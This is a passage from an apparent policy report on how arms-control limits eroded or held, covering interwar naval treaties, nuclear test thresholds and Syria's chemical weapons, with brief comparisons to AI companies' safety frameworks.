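Navies quickly came to treat the cruiser limit as a target. Many of the cruisers Britain had built during the war displaced only about 4,500 tons. After 1922 the five powers built about fifty cruisers of roughly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because a smaller cruiser risked meeting an opponent built to the limit.

Competition had also moved to the ships that the Washington treaty did not limit in number. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1930), the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, said that cutting the numbers of battleships and aircraft carriers had taken less than a tenth of the trouble of cutting those of unregulated classes. Countries could bargain over actual fleets once they had accepted a ceiling, but for the unregulated classes they had to bargain over one another's plans.

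The 1930 limits shifted the competition again, this time to light cruisers. Japan already had its 12 heavy cruisers built or under way, so it designed the Mogami class as "light" cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, in turrets it could later replace with 8-inch ones. It did so after the treaties expired. The United States answered with large light cruisers of its own. Winston Churchill had seen the gap within weeks of the treaty's signing. He told Parliament that the American secretary of state had told the Senate that the United States was free to build 10,000-ton cruisers with 6-inch guns.

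The negotiators did close some gaps. Under the Washington treaty, a ship of 10,000 tons or less did not count as an aircraft carrier, and Japan began a carrier, *Ryūjō*, with a planned weight of about 8,000 tons. The 1930 treaty redefined carriers to include ships of any size. The United States had stretched a different rule, which allowed an extra 3,000 tons of protection on existing ships, to build two carriers of about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000.

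Some navies simply misreported their ships' weight. The actual tonnages below are approximate, and reference works differ by a few hundred tons.

| Ship or class | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara-class cruisers, Italy | 10,000 | 11,500 | 15% |
| Mogami-class cruisers, Japan | 8,500 | 11,000 | 29% |
| *Admiral Hipper*, cruiser, Germany | 10,000 | 14,000 | 40% |
| *Littorio*, battleship, Italy | 35,000 | 40,700 | 16% |
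| *Bismarck*, battleship, Germany | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| *King George V*, battleship, Britain | 35,000 | 36,700 | 5% |
| *North Carolina*, battleship, United States | 35,000 | 36,600 | 5% |

Germany had accepted the limits through separate agreements with Britain. Ships exceeded the limits for different reasons. Britain and the United States finished theirs after the war had begun, and some of the extra weight came from late additions. Japan had secretly planned for the Mogami-class cruisers to exceed 8,500 tons, then added more weight when the first ships proved unstable and their hulls cracked. Other designers were so careful that their ships came out underweight, such as the American cruiser *Pensacola*, which was about 900 tons below the limit.

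The treaties did not provide for inspectors, and governments were reluctant to accuse each other. Matthew Wright, a historian writing for the website Navy General Board, explains that accusing a country of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law, which required solid evidence that nobody had. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British could work out that it was well over the limit, but they did not complain publicly.

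### Why the drafters included escalator clauses

An escalator clause lets a country exceed a limit if another country has exceeded it or refuses to accept it, much like the rival clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks. The first was in the 1930 treaty. France and Italy could not settle their naval rivalry and rejected the new totals for smaller ships. Britain might have to match whatever they built in the Mediterranean, so it would accept a limit only if the treaty let it exceed that limit when necessary. If construction by a country outside the limits threatened one of the three that had accepted them, the threatened country could exceed its limit after giving notice and reasons, and the other two could then make a proportionate increase. MacDonald said there was very little danger that anyone would invoke the clause, according to The Spectator (1930).

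In 1936, Britain invoked the escalator clause of the 1930 London Naval Treaty. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its 150,000-ton limit because countries outside the agreement had begun or planned more than 70 submarines in Europe. The United States said that it would "very reluctantly" keep the same amount. Japan then announced that it would keep extra submarines as well as destroyers, though Britain had claimed only destroyers. None of this broke the treaty, the newspaper noted, but a problem that began in the Mediterranean had spread to the Pacific.

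By then Japan had decided to leave the system. It had accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases on most of their Pacific islands. Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes the judgement that this promise, combined with the ratio, left Japan in unchallengeable control of East Asian waters. But many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, which under the treaty's terms ended the agreement for all five countries.

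Japan then demanded an equal limit for every navy. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, objected in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that equal fleets would make Japan superior, because the United States had more to defend. Churchill had argued in 1930, for the same reason, that equality with the United States left Britain weaker. Even when a ratio fixes the number of ships, governments can disagree about whether those numbers make them equally safe.

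Japan walked out of the next London conference in January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty without it that March. The new treaty limited only the size and guns of each type of ship. It dropped the limits on total tonnage because every country at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue them. Davis told the Senate that Japan had abandoned the Washington treaty because it was too rigid, and that a more flexible one might last longer.

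The text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, had separate escalators for a battleship's guns and its weight:

- Guns could not exceed 14 inches. If any of the five Washington powers had failed to accept this by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the limit would automatically become 16 inches.
- Battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, any party could announce that it needed to exceed them too, giving the extent and its reasons. The parties would then try to keep the increase small. After three months, each was free to depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

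### How the gun limit returned to 16 inches

By January 1937 Britain was preparing to tell Japan that every other major naval power had agreed to a 14-inch limit on battleship guns, apart from an exception for two Soviet ships. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (1937) that Japan would not accept limits on the quality of ships without limits on their quantity. Japan formally refused the 14-inch limit on 27 March, and the limit rose five days later. In June the United States asked all the Washington powers to keep to 14 inches anyway. Japan refused again, and the United States gave its new battleships 16-inch guns.

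Britain had pressed hardest for the lower limit, largely to save money. Wright explains that it had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before the deadline had passed. It therefore built the five ships of the King George V class with the smaller, 14-inch guns. The clause protected countries that could wait to see what Japan did, which Britain could not do.

### How the battleship limit rose to 45,000 tons

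Reports soon suggested that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. In February 1938 it refused to give Britain, France and the United States any information or assurances. Japan argued that a weaker navy needed secrecy.

A country could invoke the escalator clause only if there was an actual ship that exceeded the limits. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), Hull admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship. A *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records a dispute within the American government. Davis thought the United States could not certify that Japan had exceeded the limits and should instead use the clause for changed circumstances. That clause allowed a country to change only its building programme for the year, but the navy wanted to be free of the limits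 altogether.

The governments got around the problem by treating Japan's silence as evidence. Britain said in its note, summarised in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, that it had to regard the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them. British and American officials suspected ships of about 43,000 tons, but *Yamato*, which Japan had begun in November 1937, would displace more than 60,000.

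The three governments then disagreed about how far to raise the tonnage limit. The United States at first wanted no upper limit. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that the British negotiators argued that even a high limit was better than none, and that the French feared an open-ended increase would encourage other European navies to build larger ships of every kind. Britain wanted a figure nearer 40,000 tons, partly because its home dockyards could not take much wider ships. In May, the United States offered a choice between 45,000 tons and no limit, according to Hull's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*.

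On 30 June 1938, Britain, France and the United States agreed to raise the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, an increase of 29 percent. Britain signed a similar agreement with Germany the same day. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that the new limit was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest everyone would accept (Hansard, 1938). Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. France planned to stay at 35,000 as long as no European country except Britain exceeded that, according to the Evening Post's *Capital Ships* (1938).

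The parties raised the limits because one country would not accept them. Nobody had found that larger ships or guns were less dangerous than the drafters had supposed, so neither increase was a correction. The increases don't fit salami tactics well either, because the parties had written down the conditions for them in advance and announced each change openly.

The clauses helped keep countries in the agreement. Britain would probably not have limited its destroyers in 1930, or its battleships in 1936, without the right to respond to building by countries outside the treaty. After Japan's refusal, the remaining parties still had an upper limit and a duty to tell each other what they were building. But the clauses also let Japan's decision raise the limit for everyone else. Germany could then build 45,000-ton battleships for the North Sea because of a ship that Japan might be building in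 the Pacific. The parties raised the limit on suspicion rather than proof, though the suspicion turned out to be correct.

### Whether the treaties worked

The strongest evidence for the treaties is the pause in battleship building. Britain began two new battleships in December 1922, as the Washington treaty allowed, and none of the five powers began another for ten years. MacDonald estimated that the 1930 treaty alone would save Britain about £67 million: £4 million by scrapping surplus battleships early, £50 million by not replacing old ones and £13 million on smaller ships. That was more than Britain then spent on its whole navy in a year. But MacDonald was defending his own treaty, and his estimate assumed that Britain would otherwise have built all the ships in question.

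Other accounts give more weight to the system's troubles. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on 1927 to 1936, describes attempts to extend and maintain the limits despite British-American rivalry and, later, threats from Japan and Germany. Robert Kaufman argues in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) that the treaties restrained the democracies more than Japan. Emily Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), gives more credit to the Washington settlement, which dealt with political disputes in the Pacific as well as ships, than to the later conferences, which concentrated on weapons.

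Both the savings and the harm are hard to measure because nobody knows what the navies would have built without limits. For years, the US Congress refused to pay for all the ships the treaties allowed. That weakens both the complaint that the treaties held the American navy back and the claim that they saved American taxpayers large sums.

The verdicts are easier to reconcile if they are applied to different periods. The limits on battleships held well until the early 1930s, while governments were short of money and Japan still accepted the ratio. They failed after Japan rejected the ratio, and Britain formally renounced the remaining limits when war began in September 1939.

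Cheating had little to do with the collapse. Japan gave notice in 1934 because it objected to the ratio, before it had finished the first Mogami and before *Gorizia* reached Gibraltar. Hidden cheating could not trigger an escalator clause, and the 1936 weight clause did not cover cheating by a party to the treaty in any case. Cheating also exceeded the limits by much less than Japan did after it withdrew. The four Mogamis together exceeded their declared weight by about 10,000 tons, a tenth of Japan's allowance for light cruisers, while *Yamato* alone exceeded the old battleship limit by more than 25,000. Cheating and withdrawal may both have reflected the Japanese navy's dislike of the limits, but they called for different remedies, because catching the overweight cruisers, which inspectors could have done, would not have kept Japan in a treaty whose ratio it no longer accepted.

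## Nuclear testing: from a 150-kiloton limit to zero

The British could estimate *Gorizia*'s weight while it was in dock at Gibraltar, but during the Cold War American officials had to judge the size of Soviet nuclear tests from vibrations recorded thousands of kilometres away. For more than a decade, Americans argued over whether some of those tests had exceeded a limit of 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Negotiators later replaced that limit with a complete ban, and governments now argue about far smaller explosions.

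### How the limits tightened

Radioactive fallout prompted the first calls for a test ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with more than twice the expected force, and its fallout gave 23 Japanese fishermen radiation sickness. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test underground, so the number of tests did not fall.

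In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. The US Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990, but both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). But it can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have only signed it. The major powers instead observe voluntary moratoria on testing. The last confirmed Soviet test was in 1990, the last British test in 1991, the last American in 1992, and the last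 French and Chinese in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

### Estimating yield from an earthquake scale

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, much as an earthquake does. Seismologists calculate a magnitude from station recordings of the waves, then convert it into a yield, the energy of the explosion, by comparing it with explosions of known yield. As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by about 0.75. A small error in magnitude therefore causes a large error in the estimated yield, and adding 0.23 to the magnitude doubles the estimate.

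The United States knew the yields of its own tests in Nevada, but not those of Soviet tests in Kazakhstan. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the colder rock beneath Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same bomb would therefore produce a higher seismic magnitude in Kazakhstan. If the difference were 0.23, a Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would look like a 300-kiloton test in Nevada.

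In 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration began correcting for this difference. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objected that the correction made tests of about 300 kilotons count as within the limit, sparing the administration a confrontation with the Soviet Union. But the administration had a physical reason for the change. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that failing to account properly for the geology had produced false charges of cheating. The change resembles an AI company weakening a threshold by changing the evaluation, but by the standard this report applies to AI policies, it was a correction, even though it made the Soviet Union look better.

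### What an estimate near the limit could prove

Even with the right correction, the estimates were uncertain. American officials said the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate 95 percent of the time, so a test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300. In 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

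*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reached a different conclusion. About 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Random error would produce this pattern, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly above it. A separate study found that the seven largest Soviet tests up to 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union seems to have treated the limit as a target, as navies had done with the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers.

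The Office of Technology Assessment also explained why a factor-of-two uncertainty in measured yield did not make it safe to test at twice the limit. A 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 kilotons or below. The chance that two such explosions would both measure that low was about 1 in 1,600, and the chance for three was 1 in 64,000.

This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, a country could cheat without its tests measuring below 150 kilotons, because officials would hesitate to accuse it over an estimate of 170. Second, the odds apply only to random errors. If the correction for geology was too large, every Soviet test would look smaller than it was, and more measurements of the same kind would not reveal the error. The Soviet Union could have exploited that error only if it knew about it, but the critics of 1977 were right that a great deal depended on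 the correction.

### Calibration, and a rising standard of proof

The remedy was to measure a Soviet test directly. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The American method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed indicated the yield. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so scientists could check one method against the other. One later seismic estimate put the Soviet test at 112 kilotons.

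A single explosion, announced in advance, gave seismologists a known yield for calibrating their estimates of other Soviet tests, but it could not prove that earlier tests had complied. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's findings on the two treaties, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed new verification rules for both on 1 June 1990. The treaties took effect that December, after the Soviet Union had conducted its last test.

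The agreement took so long partly because American officials had raised their standard of proof. In 1974 they accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two. In the 1980s they asked for a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people thought they had chosen the figure for that reason. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty so that testing could continue. Neither writer was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the agency's study and Paine campaigned for a ban. Some specialists thought better measurement was necessary, and *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that distant seismic stations were not accurate enough. But the danger from a somewhat oversized test had not obviously grown since 1974. People who dislike a limit can therefore obstruct it by demanding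 more proof than anyone can supply, as well as by loosening the test for compliance.

AI companies face a similar problem when a model's results fall in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", but seismologists had several advantages. They agreed on what they were measuring and could calibrate their methods against a bomb of known yield, whereas nobody has a model known to sit exactly at a biological-weapons threshold. They could also compare more than 200 Soviet tests, while an AI company has only a few models, which differ from one another. Finally, a rival government measured the Soviet tests, but an AI company usually interprets its own results.

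### Why negotiators chose zero

A limit of zero was harder to verify than one of 10 kilotons. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment outlined a gradual approach, starting at 10 kilotons and lowering the limit as monitoring improved. Almost all experts agreed that monitoring could detect tests above 10 kilotons even if a country tried to hide them.

When talks on a comprehensive test ban began in Geneva in 1994, the five recognised nuclear powers privately discussed which small explosions to allow. The fullest account is *Unfinished Business*, a history published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, adds the yields Russia and France wanted.

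| Country | What it wanted to keep |
|---|---|
| United States | Experiments equivalent to about 4 pounds of TNT; the Pentagon later sought 500 tons |
| Russia | Tests of 10 to 200 tons |
| France | Tests of 10 to 200 tons, and "safety tests" in exceptional circumstances |
| Britain | "Safety tests" in exceptional circumstances; later supported the Pentagon's 500 tons |
| China | Explosions for peaceful purposes, but no weapons tests that released nuclear energy |

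Zero was the natural limit for countries to agree on, as it had been for poison gas, because any higher limit would have favoured some of them over others. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the other powers believed that the United States could learn much about weapon design from an experiment with a yield of 4 pounds. China feared that it lacked the technology to do the same, so it preferred to ban such experiments. Two American researchers, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, calculated that tests of 100 to 200 tons would help a country develop new hydrogen bomb designs.

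But zero had been just as prominent in 1994, when the UNIDIR history suggests that many non-nuclear countries would have tolerated the smallest experiments in return for a quick treaty. The politics changed in May 1995, when countries made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent and the nuclear powers promised "utmost restraint" in testing. China tested a bomb four days later. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests, and the Pentagon's interest in a 500-ton limit became public. The non-nuclear countries then rejected any threshold.

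Shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine, and American campaigners collected more than 35,000 letters and messages supporting a full ban. In early August, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, reported that explosions below one kiloton would do little to keep existing weapons safe. France accepted a limit of zero on 10 August. President Bill Clinton accepted it the next day in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995), rejecting the Pentagon's request. Britain followed in September, and Russia and China formally agreed in 1996.

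Verification was at first an argument for allowing small experiments, since nobody could reliably detect them. By 1995, opponents of these experiments were using it to argue for a complete ban. If the treaty allowed tiny explosions at test sites, they said, inspectors would struggle to tell them from forbidden ones. Under a complete ban, inspectors who found evidence of a nuclear explosion would not need to estimate its size.

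The nuclear powers asked for something in return. Clinton promised generous funding for the weapons laboratories, kept the ability to resume testing, and reserved the right to withdraw if the government could no longer vouch for a key type of weapon. China proposed an exception for peaceful explosions by the nuclear powers. India's proposal to include any country that had already conducted a "peaceful" explosion, as India said it had done in 1974, showed how easily an exception could widen. The final treaty has no such exception, though its members could later agree by consensus to create one.

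### What counts as zero

The treaty does not define "explosion". Negotiators understood the word to cover any supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. A subcritical experiment squeezes plutonium with chemical explosives, but the chain reaction dies out, so the experiment is legal. A hydronuclear experiment becomes slightly supercritical and may release less energy than a few pounds of TNT. It is illegal, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell from a subcritical one.

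The treaty's monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more anywhere, and much smaller ones near some former test sites. A country can try to muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a National Academies of Sciences study which found that decoupling could shrink the apparent yield 70-fold in salt and 20- to 40-fold in hard rock. A 200-ton test muffled 40-fold would look like a 5-ton test. The treaty allows on-site inspections, but only after it takes effect.

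Choosing zero therefore moved the uncertainty to much smaller explosions without removing it. Under the old limit, a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Now the main doubts concern explosions below about half a kiloton, or somewhat more if a country muffles them well. According to the same study, tests below 100 tons can still help a country check a weapon's safety or develop simple low-yield bombs, and tests of 100 tons to one kiloton can help it improve more advanced designs.

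### Accusations and threats to resume

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty. President Vladimir Putin said this matched the position of the United States, which had never ratified it, and that Russia would test only if the United States did. That condition works much like a rival clause. The withdrawal was not a correction, because Russia gave no evidence that testing had become less harmful. However, it left the moratorium in place.

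On 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the order went to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy tests warheads, and that some people thought Trump meant missile tests. Days later, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin then asked officials for proposals on preparing to test. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

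On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of conducting a muffled nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for others with yields of hundreds of tons. A colleague, Christopher Yeaw, later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion.

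Outside experts were less sure. The international monitoring network had recorded two tiny events twelve seconds apart, and its head, Robert Floyd, said the data could not establish their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal consistent with an explosion, but warned that an earthquake could produce a similar signal, especially at a single station. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited an earlier statement by Floyd that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. That statement is only weak evidence that China did not test, because a muffled test could be too small for the network to identify. The dispute in the 1980s was over the size of Soviet tests that everyone agreed had happened, whereas the public evidence in this case can't establish that there was a nuclear explosion.

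No government has openly conducted a nuclear test since North Korea in 2017. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (Singh, 2026) describes this as an effort to get better at detecting muffled tests. In mid-November, Floyd warned that a single nuclear test could trigger a "domino effect" (Sputnik, *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织*, 2026).

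### Why the major powers have held back

How little countries needed to test best explains who stopped and when. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests, more than any other country, and could study its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes experts who said that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and could catch up. France completed six more tests before it stopped, and China went on testing until weeks before the treaty was finished. India refused to sign because it wanted to keep its options open, and it tested two years later.

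The 150-kiloton limit was an arbitrary number in a treaty that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified, yet both apparently kept to it. They could still develop new warheads below the limit, so they gave up little by complying.

The clear line matters more for small tests. The Pentagon wanted to keep conducting tests of up to 500 tons, but no major power has openly conducted one since 1996. If the charge against China is true, the ban did not prevent the test but did give China a reason to hide it. Monitoring would then have limited the test's size, because a secret test has to be small. Monitoring can't stop a country that is willing to test openly, as India, Pakistan and North Korea were.

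China will be the hardest case for the ban. It has acknowledged only 45 tests and is rapidly expanding its arsenal, so it probably has more to gain from testing than the United States or Russia. AI companies have even stronger reasons to cross their own red lines. The weapons laboratories could maintain their existing bombs without testing, but AI companies have no substitute for building more capable models, because that is how they compete.

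## Chemical weapons: non-use in the Second World War and the red line in Syria

Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, but none of them used it on the battlefield in Europe. Germany had made about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than any gas the Allies possessed. Nearly seventy years later, an American president called the use of chemical weapons a red line, but Syria's government then attacked its own towns with them for more than five years.

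### Why the armies in Europe held back

Schelling thought that fear of retaliation kept the "no gas" rule in force, and there is good evidence of that fear. In 1943 a German chemical executive told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. He was wrong, but his claim gave Hitler a reason not to use them. When Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to study gas attacks on German cities, they warned that Germany would retaliate with gas and doubted that gas would be decisive.

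Japan and Italy used gas where they did not fear retaliation. From 1937 Japan repeatedly used gas in China, against troops who had few masks and no gas of their own. It did not wage a similar campaign against American forces, who could have retaliated. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, though it had joined the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty banning gas in war.

But deterrence doesn't explain why the United States didn't use gas in the Pacific. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate, and American planners had considered gassing Japanese soldiers dug into island caves. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes the restraint to the habits of armed forces. Governments had also tried to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, but those limits collapsed. Legro argues that some navies and air forces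 had built their plans around such attacks, whereas armies had never made gas an important part of theirs. Gas depended on the wind, slowed an advance and forced the attacker's own soldiers into protective clothing, so few commanders asked to use it.

Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), replies that the ban itself helped make gas unattractive. Decades of treaties had marked gas as illegitimate, so officers had less reason to prepare for gas warfare, and the decision to use it fell to national leaders. This explanation fits the American case better than deterrence does. But the norm did not protect China or Ethiopia, which had no means of retaliating.

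### A loosely worded warning

When the uprising against Syria's President Bashar al-Assad became a civil war, the rebels also could not answer a chemical attack in kind, so any deterrent had to come from abroad.

On 20 August 2012, a reporter asked President Barack Obama about possible military action in Syria. Obama replied that the red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", according to the transcript quoted by The World (2016). He said that would "change my calculus" and also spoke of "enormous consequences".

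Obama had neither said how many weapons made a "whole bunch" nor promised to attack, but many people heard a promise. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012) described his red line as a line for American military intervention. The vague wording allowed Obama to respond mildly to a small attack, but the firmer reading made any mild response look like a retreat.

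The small attacks began four months later. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, dates the first credible one to 23 December 2012, in Homs. In April 2013 the White House told senators that American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. The White House wanted firmer proof before acting. By June it was confident that the government had carried out several attacks, which it thought had killed 100 to 150 people, and Obama responded by promising the rebels more military support.

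On 21 August 2013 government forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, the rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. UN inspectors had arrived in Damascus three days earlier to investigate previous attacks. The Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* gives an estimate of 1,400 dead, close to the American government's figure, while British intelligence counted at least 350. Nobody has shown whether Assad meant to kill so many people at once, but he had reason to expect a weak response because the earlier attacks had brought no military action against him.

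### A disarmament deal instead of a strike

Obama prepared to bomb Syria, but he had little support. On 29 August the British Parliament voted against joining the attack. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress, which looked likely to refuse. Then the secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons, and Russia took up the idea. By 14 September the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan, and Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans making, keeping and using such weapons.

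Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals. The last of the chemicals due to be destroyed abroad left Syria by ship in June 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the Chemical Weapons Convention, later confirmed that all the declared chemicals removed from Syria had been destroyed, along with the 27 declared production facilities.

The inspectors could certify only what Syria had declared. They soon found gaps in the declaration, and by 2021 the government had amended it 17 times, according to Al-Bab (2021), a website on Middle Eastern politics. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, still said in January 2017 that Syria had verifiably given up its stockpile. Less than three months later, government aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

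### Chlorine below the line

In spring 2014, while ships were still removing the declared stockpile, government helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine, a weapon the deal barely affected, on towns in the Hama region. The treaty forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chlorine. But countries can keep chlorine for purposes such as purifying water, and Syria did not declare any as part of its arsenal.

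Syrian engineers adapted the "barrel bombs" that the same helicopters already dropped, replacing the explosives with industrial gas cylinders. One cylinder held about 71 kilograms of chlorine, in theory enough to fill a housing block with a lethal concentration, but most attacks killed few people or nobody. Schneider and Lütkefend confirmed 336 chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018, about 300 of them with chlorine. Medical workers and rescuers counted 188 deaths directly from chlorine, fewer than one per attack, but treated more than 5,000 injured people.

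These attacks still helped the government. During a rebel offensive in Idlib province in 2015, only three of 58 chlorine attacks hit contested areas. Most hit towns behind rebel lines. Chlorine sinks into basements, where families sheltered from ordinary bombs. Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that the government wanted to make life in these towns unbearable, so that people would flee or stop supporting the rebels.

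Proving who was responsible for an attack took much longer than carrying it out. Chlorine disperses quickly, many of its symptoms have other possible causes, and two-thirds of the attacks with a recorded time happened in the dark. There were also political obstacles. The UN did not create a body to assign blame until August 2015. That body held the government responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack, and Russia then used its veto to end the investigations, as Al-Bab (2020) recounts. A new OPCW team took over, but it did not publicly blame the Syrian air force for a 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita until January 2026, according to Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026).

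The available counts differ partly because they apply different standards of proof.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPPi, January 2019 | Attacks with credible evidence, out of 498 reports | 336 |
| GPPi, May 2020 | The same, out of 519 reports | 349 |
| OPCW fact-finding mission | Cases of confirmed or likely use, out of more than 70 it examined | 20 |
| UN and OPCW investigators with power to assign blame | Attacks attributed to the Syrian government | At least 10 |

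GPPi counts an attack as "credibly substantiated" if it has one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones. Its study attributes about 98 percent of the attacks to the Syrian government and the rest to the Islamic State group. The OPCW requires more evidence and examined far fewer cases, so its lower figure doesn't show that the other attacks never happened. But a government that waited for an official finding of blame before acting would have had about ten occasions to act, most of them years after the attack.

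### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

President Donald Trump responded to the Khan Shaykhun attack within three days, firing 59 cruise missiles at the airbase from which the planes had taken off. The OPCW has not confirmed a sarin attack since. But government forces, which had been firing chlorine rockets around Damascus before the strike, kept doing so until early 2018. On 4 February 2018 a helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders near the town of Saraqeb, and the United States did not launch missiles in response.

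On 7 April 2018 two gas cylinders fell on apartment buildings in Douma, the last rebel-held town near Damascus, and killed at least 43 people. By Schneider and Lütkefend's count, this was the Syrian government's 324th confirmed chemical attack. Horrifying pictures spread around the world, and a week later the United States, Britain and France struck three sites connected with Syria's chemical weapons programme.

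They had found no later attack by January 2019, though the United States accused the government of using chlorine again that May. The strikes may have had some effect, but the government also had less use for chlorine, because Douma's defenders surrendered almost immediately after the attack and the government had by then retaken most of the large rebel areas outside the northwest. The halt in confirmed sarin attacks is better evidence of deterrence, because the war continued for a year after the 2017 strike and the government kept using chlorine. But sarin attacks had been rare, so a year without one could be chance, or the government could have been short of sarin.

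### Whether the red line failed

Critics argue that Obama damaged American credibility by threatening force and then not using it. Some also say that his retreat encouraged Russia to seize Crimea six months later. Political scientists dispute how much one retreat affects the next crisis, and Crimea is a poor test, since Russia was reacting to the fall of a friendly government in Ukraine.

The critics have a stronger case within Syria, where the deal failed to stop chemical attacks. About 90 percent of the confirmed attacks came after Ghouta, though that figure overstates the change because it compares more than four years with eight months. Confirmed attacks averaged about four a month before Ghouta and between five and six a month afterwards. That increase is too small to show that the deal made attacks much more frequent, and some of it may reflect better reporting.

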